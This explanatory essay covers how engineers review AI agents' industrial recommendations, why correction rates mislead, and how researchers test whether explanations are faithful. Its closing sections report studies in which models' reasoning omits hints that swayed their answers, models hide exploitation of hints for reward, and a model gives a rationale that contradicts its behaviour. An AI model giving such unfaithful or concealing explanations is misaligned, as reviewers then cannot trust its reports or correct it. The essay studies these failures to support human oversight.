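# Whether engineers understand AI recommendations, and what their correction rates show

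## What happens when an engineer reviews an agent's recommendation?

In factories, power stations and planning offices, AI systems now recommend what to do next, and a person, called the reviewer, can accept, change or reject each recommendation. For example, a scheduling system proposes an order for tomorrow's jobs, or an inspection camera flags a circuit board as defective. Some of these systems are agents, meaning that they work through several steps on their own, such as pulling sensor data, searching a maintenance log and comparing the two, before they recommend anything. Many recommendations come with an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to tell the reviewer why the system made the recommendation.

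Engineers review an agent's recommendations because agents make mistakes and somebody has to answer for the result. In Europe, the law is another reason. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight by people who can correctly interpret the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the European research project EXPLAIN (2022 to 2025), describes many of these requirements as directly relevant to industrial systems that involve safety. A company can easily count how often reviewers change or reject a recommendation, which is the correction rate. But this rate only records their decisions, and it is harder to establish whether they understand the output.

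### One pump, two possible faults

In a hypothetical example, a cooling-water pump has a vibration sensor bolted to the housing of one of its two shaft bearings. Worn bearings shake, so a rising vibration reading is a standard reason to suspect the bearing. A maintenance agent reviews the sensor data overnight, finds that the reading has climbed for ten days, and recommends replacing the bearing at the next stop. It cites the ten-day trend, which anyone can confirm in the data. But the bearing is fine, and the reading climbed because the bolt worked loose and the sensor began to rattle.

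The engineer reviewing this recommendation sees nearly the same screen whether the bearing is worn or the mount is loose, so her decision has four possible outcomes.

| | She accepts | She changes or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing is worn (right recommendation) | A fitter replaces the bearing in time | The worn bearing stays in and the pump eventually fails |
| The mount is loose (wrong recommendation) | A fitter replaces a sound bearing | The sound bearing stays in |

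Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in a widely used account of how people work with automation, called the corresponding failures misuse and disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an industrial example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

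Reliance comes in degrees, which the table leaves out. Lee and See acknowledged the same simplification in their own work, which treated reliance as on or off. An engineer may agree with the diagnosis but move the job to next month, or order an inspection instead of a replacement. Wrong rejections are also easier to discover than wrong acceptances. If the engineer wrongly rejects a recommendation to replace a pump's bearing, the pump seizes and people ask questions. But no one may ever discover that she

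wrongly accepted one. Suppose the real fault is a loose sensor. The fitter removes it to fit the new bearing, then bolts it back on tightly. The reading drops, and everyone concludes that the agent was right.

### What the screen can show

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the system's output. In an electronics factory that took part in the EXPLAIN Project, inspectors saw the suspect area of a circuit board highlighted next to a picture of a good component. For the pump, the image would be a chart of vibration by frequency and time, with a bright patch on it. A list of influential inputs ranks the measurements, for example with vibration at this bearing first and motor current a distant second. A written rationale gives the reasoning in sentences, such as "Vibration has risen steadily, which is consistent with bearing wear." Cited evidence is a link to the sensor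 trace or log entry itself. A record of steps lists what the agent looked up, in what order, and the results. A careful reader could notice from it that the agent never looked up when anyone last checked the sensor mount.

In the project's prototypes, operators could also see a similar past case, a band showing how uncertain a forecast was, or a counterfactual curve (the course the signal would have taken if nothing had been wrong).

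Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For complex models, explanations such as heatmaps and input lists usually come from a separate calculation that developers run after building the model. Either the explanation or the recommendation can therefore be poor when the other is good, and a separate test is needed to check whether the explanation reflects how the model produced the recommendation. Designers distinguish the explanation from the recommendation, but the EXPLAIN Project found that operators often don't, which suggests that a silly-looking heatmap could lead them to distrust a sound model.

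There is some disagreement about whether ranking a model's inputs helps operators. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* that such rankings make sense to data scientists but rarely give a factory operator anything to act on. Their example is a fatigue monitor whose top predictors include the angular velocity of a sensor on the worker's chest. They think the shop floor needs an instruction instead, such as to lower the bench. Yet power-plant operators in a 2024 evaluation within the EXPLAIN Project rated the input ranking the most helpful feature on their dashboard. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because an input in a power plant tends to be a sensor in a known place, so a field operator can use the ranking to decide where to go. For the pump, the ranking would send someone to the right place for the wrong reason, and that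 person might well find the loose bolt.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. They define reliance as behaviour, though people who discuss AI at work often use the two words interchangeably. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a chain they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own judgement also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

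Other researchers define trust as the intention that follows from the attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, an engineer with the same opinion of the agent in both cases might accept its advice on a standby pump without checking it, but double-check its advice on the only pump that cools a furnace.

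A reviewer understands a recommendation to the extent that she can explain why the agent made it. Trust, reliance and understanding can each occur without the other two. An engineer may trust an agent that has been right a dozen times this year, yet reject its recommendation without opening the chart because the store has no spare bearing. She may rely on an agent she thinks poorly of, accepting advice she can't explain because forty items are waiting and a rejection needs a written reason. Or she may understand a recommendation without trusting or relying on it, as when she traces it to a single sensor, explains exactly how a loose bolt produced it, rejects it, and thinks less of the agent from then on.

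The engineer's decision to accept or reject a recommendation doesn't prove whether she understood the agent's reasoning. She could walk past the pump, see the sensor wobble and reject the recommendation without knowing anything about how the agent arrived at it. She could also explain the agent's reasoning perfectly and still accept the recommendation, because the reasoning is sensible and only the sensor reading is false.

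Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation that begin with an accurate mental model, one that lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. On that view, trust depends on understanding. For Lee and See, trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Both views can be right if understanding comes in degrees, with the engineer knowing enough to predict the agent roughly and trusting it for the rest. Engineers should then match their trust to the system's real ability, which Lee and See call calibration, and do so separately for each function. For this agent, that might mean a good deal of trust in its reading of trends and almost none in its ability to notice a faulty sensor.

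### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a decision aid at the expense of one's own checking. Parasuraman and Riley linked over-reliance to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. They listed workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the visibility of its state among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. High reliability can discourage checking, since an agent that has been right about fifty pumps in a row gives the engineer a fairly good reason to stop opening the chart. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later distinguished errors of commission, such as replacing a sound bearing because the agent recommended it, from errors of omission, such as missing a failing pump because the agent raised no alert. They concluded that the bias affects experts as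 well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Their evidence predates today's agents, but researchers are still studying the bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another that treats it as too much trust. The remedy may be to interrupt the reviewer if she is taking a shortcut, or to show her the agent's record of mistakes if she trusts it too much.

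Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. After one mistake involving the loose sensor, then, the engineer might reject the next few recommendations too, including correct ones about worn bearings. Industrial alarms make many such mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose one pump in 1,000 has a worn bearing, and an alarm detects every worn bearing but also goes off for 1% of healthy pumps. It will go off about eleven times per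 1,000 pumps, and ten of those alarms will be false.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. This is compatible with the earlier finding of aversion if the difference is whether people had seen the algorithm err, and Logg and colleagues describe the earlier results as reactions to a visible error. An engineer might therefore follow an agent's recommendations closely at first, and less closely after a month of seeing it make mistakes.

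Dietvorst's dissertation, also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and it hardly mattered how large a modification they could make. These were forecasting experiments, not maintenance reviews, but if engineers behave similarly, some of the small edits in a company's log will reflect a wish to keep some control over the decision rather than an error in the recommendation.

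### What operators ask an explanation to do

The EXPLAIN Project asked people in the process industries (pulp, power, mining and similar continuous production) what they want to know. Across its use cases, it found that operators think in causes, whereas standard input rankings often rest on correlations. For the pump, an operator would want to know what is shaking, but the ranking can only show which reading rose with the alarm. Operators also wanted to see similar past cases, especially with the logbook entry recording what people did about them. They wanted the system to alert them and leave the action to them. The project recommends showing how uncertain a prediction is, although participants varied in how well they understood the uncertainty band on the screen.

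*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes work with operators of the chemical process that turns wood into pulp. Adjustments to this process can take hours to show their effect, which makes forecasts especially useful. The researchers interviewed five operators, ran design workshops with six, and tested the result with three people new to the project. The operators wanted brief, direct and honest exchanges. They considered an overview of the sensors behind each prediction essential, and they liked a graph into which they could drag a hypothetical adjustment to see how it changed the forecast. They were much less interested in just rating the system's predictions. "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI," one of them said. A company that hopes to learn from its reviewers' corrections may therefore stop receiving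 them if the reviewers get nothing in return.

Production planners gave similar answers. *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) surveyed all 11 planners for a manufacturer's German plants about optimisation software that would rearrange their schedules. Six would not trust a schedule that the software had repaired after a missed delivery unless it came with additional information, and eight felt that way about the daily plan. For the repaired schedule, no planner accepted a good track record as sufficient by itself. The researchers had expected little interest in algorithmic detail, but eight planners asked for a detailed description of the algorithms. However, nine wanted the information about the search for a solution to fit in a tooltip. One planner suggested resolving this conflict by logging the full description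 instead of displaying it.

These are the stated wishes of small groups, and Heider and colleagues accept that only trials of working versions could show what explanations do in practice. The planners were most concrete about time. They said that without explanations they would recheck every plan or ignore the software, so the researchers conclude that checking an explanation must take substantially less time than doing the job by hand. That leaves plenty of time to check an explanation of a factory schedule with dozens of interlocking constraints, but very little for the pump, where an engineer can walk over and put a hand on the sensor in a few minutes.

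## What does a correction rate measure?

Suppose the engineers at one plant have reviewed 1,000 of the agent's recommendations and changed or rejected 67 of them, a correction rate of 6.7%. In some of those 67 cases, the engineers caught a wrong recommendation, like the advice to replace a bearing in good condition. In the rest, the recommendation was right and they should have left it alone. The log counts both kinds of correction together because nobody knows for certain which recommendations are right when the engineers make their decisions.

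### The formula

Let e stand for the agent error rate, the share of all recommendations that are wrong. The engineers change or reject a share h of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false correction rate). Wrong recommendations that the engineers correct therefore make up e·h of the total. Right recommendations make up 1 − e of the total, so those that the engineers needlessly correct come to (1 − e)·f. Adding the two gives the correction rate:

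c = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The wrong recommendations that engineers accept come to e(1 − h). A plant manager probably cares most about this number, but can't calculate it from c alone.

The rates h and f correspond to the hit rate and false-alarm rate in signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who have to detect an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory helps separate two reasons why a correction rate might rise. An engineer who becomes more suspicious of everything will usually raise both h and f, whereas one who learns to recognise a rattling sensor can raise h without changing f.

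Epidemiologists have the same formula for a different purpose. A medical test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are sick. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula in the same way and then solve it for the true share, a method that dates from 1978. For the agent, the solution is

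e = (c − f) / (h − f)

A company could therefore calculate its agent's error rate from the log if it knew how often its engineers catch errors and how often they overrule good advice, but it usually knows neither. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes the same problem in disease testing, where the model has three parameters but the data provide only one piece of information.

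The observed rate c does limit what h and f can be, because it is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. At this plant, engineers who do better than chance must catch at least 6.7% of the errors and needlessly correct at most 6.7% of the right recommendations. These limits are loose, since the catch rate could still be 7% or 100%.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

Now suppose an all-knowing observer can see that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that two engineers each review all of them.

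| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 100) | 40 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overruled (of 900) | 27 | 57 |
| Total corrections | 67 | 67 |
| Catch rate (h) | 40% | 10% |
| False correction rate (f) | 3% | 6.3% |
| Errors that pass | 60 | 90 |

Both have a correction rate of 6.7%, but B lets through 50% more errors than A. Counting needless corrections makes the difference even larger. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no decision, overruling a wrong recommendation makes the decision right and overruling a right one makes it wrong. Without a reviewer, 900 decisions would be right. A's review raises that to 913, and B's lowers it to 853. B catches only slightly more errors than someone overruling 67 recommendations at random, who would catch about seven on average.

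Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relationship for such yes-or-no decisions. In their example, a system makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. All ten final decisions are right if she accepts exactly the right recommendations, but only four are if the three she rejects were all right. By the same reasoning, 67 corrections at the plant could leave anywhere from 83.3% to 96.7% of decisions right. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong can't be expected to improve on a system that is right more than half the time.

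The formula is also unreliable for B, because h and f are so close together that a small mistake in either one produces a large mistake in e. If the manager puts B's false correction rate at 6% instead of 6.3%, the formula gives an agent error rate of 17.5% when the true rate is 10%. If h and f are equal, the formula divides by zero, and B's log contains no information about the agent's error rate.

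Even with a good test, uncertainty about the test's error rates can be larger than the estimate itself. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's mistakes lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from an earlier study of the test's mistakes, which included only 32 people without HIV. A company that estimated its engineers' false correction rate from a few dozen cases would have the same problem.

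Lewis and Torgerson describe applying three different tests to the same subjects when no perfect test exists. Three tests can produce eight patterns of positives and negatives. Because the total number of subjects is fixed, only seven of the eight pattern counts are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common the disease is, plus two accuracy figures for each test. Three engineers who separately reviewed the same recommendations would also give a company seven independent counts. But the basic method assumes the tests err independently, and three engineers looking at the same misleading vibration chart would probably all miss the same loose sensor.

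### When the rate falls

The following quarter, A's corrections drop from 67 per 1,000 recommendations to 37. The agent may have improved, but the same drop would occur if the agent had stayed the same and A had stopped paying attention.

| | The agent improved | A's checking got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (of 1,000) | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overruled | 8 | 10 |
| Right ones overruled | 29 | 27 |
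| Total corrections | 37 | 37 |
| Errors that pass | 12 | 90 |

If the agent improved, A is reviewing as before, catching 40% of the errors and needlessly overruling 3% of the correct recommendations. If A's checking got worse, A now misses three quarters of the errors A used to catch. High reliability can discourage checking, as the previous section described, so a company could also see both changes at once.

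Checking whether the corrections were justified hardly helps to tell whether the agent improved or A's checking got worse. If the agent improved, 8 of the 37 corrections were justified, or 22%. If A's checking got worse, 10 were, or 27%. Both shares are far below the previous quarter's 60%, even though A's skill didn't change in the first case. As the agent's errors become rarer, a larger share of A's corrections are to recommendations that were right, for the same reason that most alarms about a rare pump fault are false. A manager who noticed that most of A's corrections were now needless might tell A to overrule the agent less often, and A would then miss some of the eight errors.

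*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates, reasons for rejection, and review times among the evidence an organisation should examine to verify human oversight. But it warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily desirable, and calls for a qualitative review of cases as well. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which concerns safety-critical work, similarly says that a record of a person accepting something doesn't establish that it is correct.

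### What the log counts as a correction

So far we have treated a correction as a clear event, but in a real log, what counts as one depends on what the software records when an engineer does anything but press "accept". A rejection with a stated reason is the easiest to count, and small edits are harder. If an engineer keeps the bearing replacement but moves it from Tuesday to Thursday, she may have found an error in the timing, or she may know that the fitter is away on Tuesday. Some edits will reflect the wish for control that Dietvorst found in his forecasting experiments.

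She might instead ask the agent to try again, and accept its second answer. Some software might log this as one acceptance, and other software as a rejection followed by an acceptance. The second method also adds a recommendation to the total, so two plants with engineers who act identically could report different rates.

A correction rate may miss recommendations that engineers ignore without rejecting them. If an engineer disagrees with a recommendation, closes the window and phones the fitter, a system that treats anything not rejected as accepted will count her disagreement as agreement. Later rework can also distort the rate. A planner may accept a schedule at six in the morning and rearrange half of it by ten. A log that closes at acceptance misses any errors the planner found in between, but one that stays open all day also records changes made for other reasons, such as a machine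 breaking down at nine.

These choices alone could produce the fall from 67 to 37, without any change in the agent or the reviewer. If 30 of A's 67 corrections were small edits and a software update stopped recording edits, the new total would be 37. It's therefore worth checking whether the definition changed before interpreting a change in the rate.

### Catching an error and fixing it

An engineer can reject the recommended bearing replacement because the trend looks odd, then order a new coupling when the real fault is a loose sensor mount. She has noticed the error but not corrected it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means noticing cues that something is wrong, which poor interfaces, lack of time and lapses of attention can impede. Intervention means being able to stop, override or modify what the system does, which requires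 skill, opportunity and resources.

The difference between catching an error and fixing it could cancel out the benefit of reviewer A's work. A caught 40 errors and missed 60. Suppose A found the right answer in 30 of the 40 cases and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining ten. The 60 missed errors, the ten bad fixes and the 27 good recommendations that A spoiled add up to 97 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without any review. A would have to fix more than 27 of the 40 errors to reduce the number of wrong decisions at all. This calculation slightly understates A's value, because an engineer who needlessly edits a sound recommendation may still produce a sound plan, and rejecting a dangerous action can be valuable even without a fix.

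### Why checking only the corrections misleads

Companies have reason to investigate corrections first, since someone has already raised a doubt about those cases. Medical researchers call the resulting problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above some threshold, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer.

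Suppose the company investigates all 67 of A's corrections and finds that 40 were justified. It doesn't investigate the 933 recommendations that A accepted, so it doesn't find the 60 errors A missed. If it calculated A's catch rate from the investigated cases alone, it would get 100%, because A caught every error in them. The false correction rate would also be 100%, because A overruled every correct recommendation in them.

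A milder version of the mistake produces more believable figures. Suppose the company also checks a random one in ten of the accepted recommendations and finds six errors among 93. If it pools everything it has checked, A appears to have caught 40 errors out of 46, or 87%, and to have overruled 27 right recommendations out of 114, or 24%. The true figures are 40% and 3%. The bias runs in the same direction in medicine. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* both describe how researchers who mostly verify positive results overestimate a test's ability to detect disease and underestimate its ability to rule it out in healthy people.

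The catch rate in this example is simple to correct. The company checked one accepted recommendation in ten, so each of the six errors it found there stands for ten. That gives an estimate of 60 missed errors and the correct catch rate of 40%. Begg and Greenes devised a widely used correction for medical tests that works in a similar way. The main finding of *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* is that this correction becomes unreliable when there are few missed cases to work from. The estimate here is based on only six. If the sample had contained three errors, the estimated catch rate would have been 57%, and if it had contained nine, 31%.

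Another bias arises if the company checks both groups, but one less thoroughly. A fitter might strip down every pump where the engineer rejected the agent's advice, while the company counts an accepted recommendation as right if nobody complains. The pump with the loose sensor would then count as a success, because the reading dropped after the fitter bolted the sensor back on. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking positive results with a better method than negative ones makes a test look more accurate in both respects.

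### What the reviewer thought before the advice

Even a perfectly measured catch rate doesn't show what an engineer would have done on her own. Suppose two engineers both accept the bearing replacement. The first had already decided the bearing was worn before she saw the recommendation, while the second had suspected the sensor until the agent changed her mind. They made the same mistake, but only the second made it because of the agent.

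Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate such cases by having people decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which she followed the advice and ended up right.
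- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so in practice, partly because some of an AI system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. The measures leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. If an engineer suspects a bearing, the system also identifies it as the fault, and she orders a new one, there is no way to tell whose judgement she relied on.

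In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. People who saw only the advice took 30% of the corrections that would have helped them (relative AI reliance) and kept 72% of their right answers (relative self-reliance). Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation took 39% and kept 69%. The rise in relative AI reliance was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small drop in relative self-reliance could easily be chance.

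A later experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than those that only listed influential features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single score might not have shown this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used an overall score, the share of cases in which people relied appropriately, and written explanations raised it by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the advice appeared. But people overruled 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance, so the improvement seems to have come from following right advice more often.

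Researchers haven't settled on these ratios as the standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes them as one of three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance, and notes that there has been little research on whether the approaches are valid across different fields. An ordinary log can't supply either ratio, because both require a human judgement made before the AI system gives its own. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no such judgement, and that people who have to state one may become anchored to it. At the plant, the engineer would have to study ten days of vibration data and write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

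### A language model in the reviewer's place

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) applied the same two ratios to language models in the role of the engineer. The task was to diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Seven models each read numerical summaries of 150 runs and classified each run as normal operation or one of five faults. They then read each summary again with an added sentence giving the diagnosis of a specialist tool, a small statistical model trained on earlier runs.

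That made 1,050 pairs of judgements. In 394 of them, either the language model or the specialist tool was right, but not both.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the specialist tool | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |

Together, the models had a relative AI reliance of 53% and a relative self-reliance of 85%. The advice raised their average accuracy from 65% to 77%, but the specialist tool alone was right 83% of the time. Someone looking only for over-reliance would have found the 15 cases in which a model abandoned a right answer but missed the 140 in which it ignored useful advice. Another 73 wrong answers came from cases where the model's own answer and the tool's diagnosis were both wrong, so rejecting the diagnosis could help only if the model found a third answer.

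The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers and accepted none of the 15 corrections offered, so the tool's advice made no difference to its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but kept only 3 of its 12 right answers.

Kim also ran a control that human studies rarely include. Each model saw the original summary a second time without advice, to measure how often its answer changed anyway. In the cases where the model had been right and the specialist tool wrong, the model never switched to the tool's wrong answer on this repeat, so the advice probably caused the copied errors.

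When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either, they abandoned fewer right answers (6 instead of 15) but missed more corrections (161 instead of 140). When Kim also reminded them of their own first diagnosis, they abandoned no right answers but missed 215 corrections. This resembles the anchoring that Schoeffer and colleagues worry about, although Kim notes that the reminder's position in the prompt could also explain it. In the original prompt, Kim described the tool's diagnosis as not being physical evidence, which may also have encouraged the models to keep their first diagnosis. An engineer who can inspect the pump has a better way to settle the disagreement, so her ratios could be quite different.

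## How can one test whether an engineer knows why the agent made its recommendation?

An engineer usually learns an agent's reasons from the explanation on her screen. For the pump, it reads "Vibration has risen steadily, which is consistent with bearing wear." She can know from this why the agent recommended a new bearing only if the sentence states what really led to the recommendation and she understands it. Asking her for the reason tests neither condition, because she can read the sentence back.

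Researchers test both the explanation and the engineer's understanding indirectly. They change the agent's input and see whether the explanation accounts for what the agent does next, and they can ask the engineer to predict what the agent will do.

### Does the explanation state the real reason?

An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the recommendation, whether or not it sounds sensible. Suppose the shift supervisor typed "probably the bearing again" in the maintenance log, and the agent recommends a new bearing because of that remark. An explanation that mentions only the ten-day trend is unfaithful, even though the trend is real and a good reason to suspect the bearing.

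Many agents use a large language model to write their rationales, and nobody can look up which part of the input decided such a model's answer. Researchers instead ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. A company could likewise run its agent with and without the supervisor's remark. If the agent recommends checking the sensor mount only when the remark is removed, the remark changed the recommendation, and the rationale should have mentioned it.

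Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put misleading cues into language models' prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later tried the method on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes how they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a rationale's length isn't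 evidence that it includes what influenced the answer. When further training had led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose trained weights are public. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the written reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size barely predicted the rate, but the type of hint affected it considerably.

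| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Of these hints, a maintenance agent is most likely to encounter the top two. Its files may well include its own earlier recommendations for the same pump and the opinions of senior staff. If agents behave like the models in this experiment, their rationales will often leave out these influences.

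The percentages are much less certain than the ranking of models or hints might suggest. A looser scoring method, which counted most mentions of a hint as an acknowledgement, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. Apparently the professor was mentioned in nearly all the reasoning, but often not as grounds for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in Anthropic's experiment, and Young thinks that more explicit hints are part of the reason. Each question was also run only once without a hint, so a few of the answers may have changed by chance. Kim's experiment on diagnostic tools, described in the previous section, controlled for this.

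Where the acknowledgement appears also matters to an engineer. Young searched for keywords separately in the models' working and in their final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of the working and 28.6% of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its working and in none of its final answers. The prompt asked the models to choose one option but not to justify it, which probably explains some of the gap. But a reviewer who sees only a short rationale could still miss an influence that appears in the full record of steps.

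### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

An explanation that leaves out the supervisor's remark may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection to hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A language model's answer comes from many calculations spread across the network, and any readable account has to omit most of them.

They tested the objection on three small language models. By the hint test alone, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then replaced the written reasoning in those explanations with three dots to see whether the model would still give the same answer. In many of the set-ups, more than 20% of the answers changed, so the reasoning had contributed something even though it never mentioned the hint. A third test removed individual reasoning steps from what the model had learned. One model looked fairly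 faithful by the three-dots test but much less so by the removal test, while another showed the opposite pattern.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models produce many explanations for the same question. If a model omits the hint only for brevity, one of its other attempts should include it. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers. So brevity seems to explain only some of the omissions, and the researchers don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

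This distinction matters more to the people who build an agent than to the engineer using it, because she gets only one rationale per recommendation. If it omits the supervisor's remark that decided the matter, she'll check the vibration trend, find it as described, and order the bearing, even though the fourteenth rationale would have mentioned the supervisor.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

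Hint tests work only if the hints fool the model, which happens less often with newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it states the real reason for the original answer (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*).

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and a₁ the share with it, the score is

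gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, if the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.3. Dividing by the error without the explanation lets us compare easy and hard cases. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations mislead.

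Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

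Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families showed smaller drops. The researchers take the drops as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outsiders lack. They may be right, but in every family the unrelated model's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit or more. By analogy, a retired fitter who had never seen the agent could look at the vibration chart and write a rationale nearly as useful as the agent's own.

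The test also measures an average, which Mayne and colleagues warn may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Their questions were about patients, employees and bank customers, each described by a short list of facts. A maintenance agent that searches logs and compares sensor traces can go wrong in many more ways between reading its data and giving its rationale.

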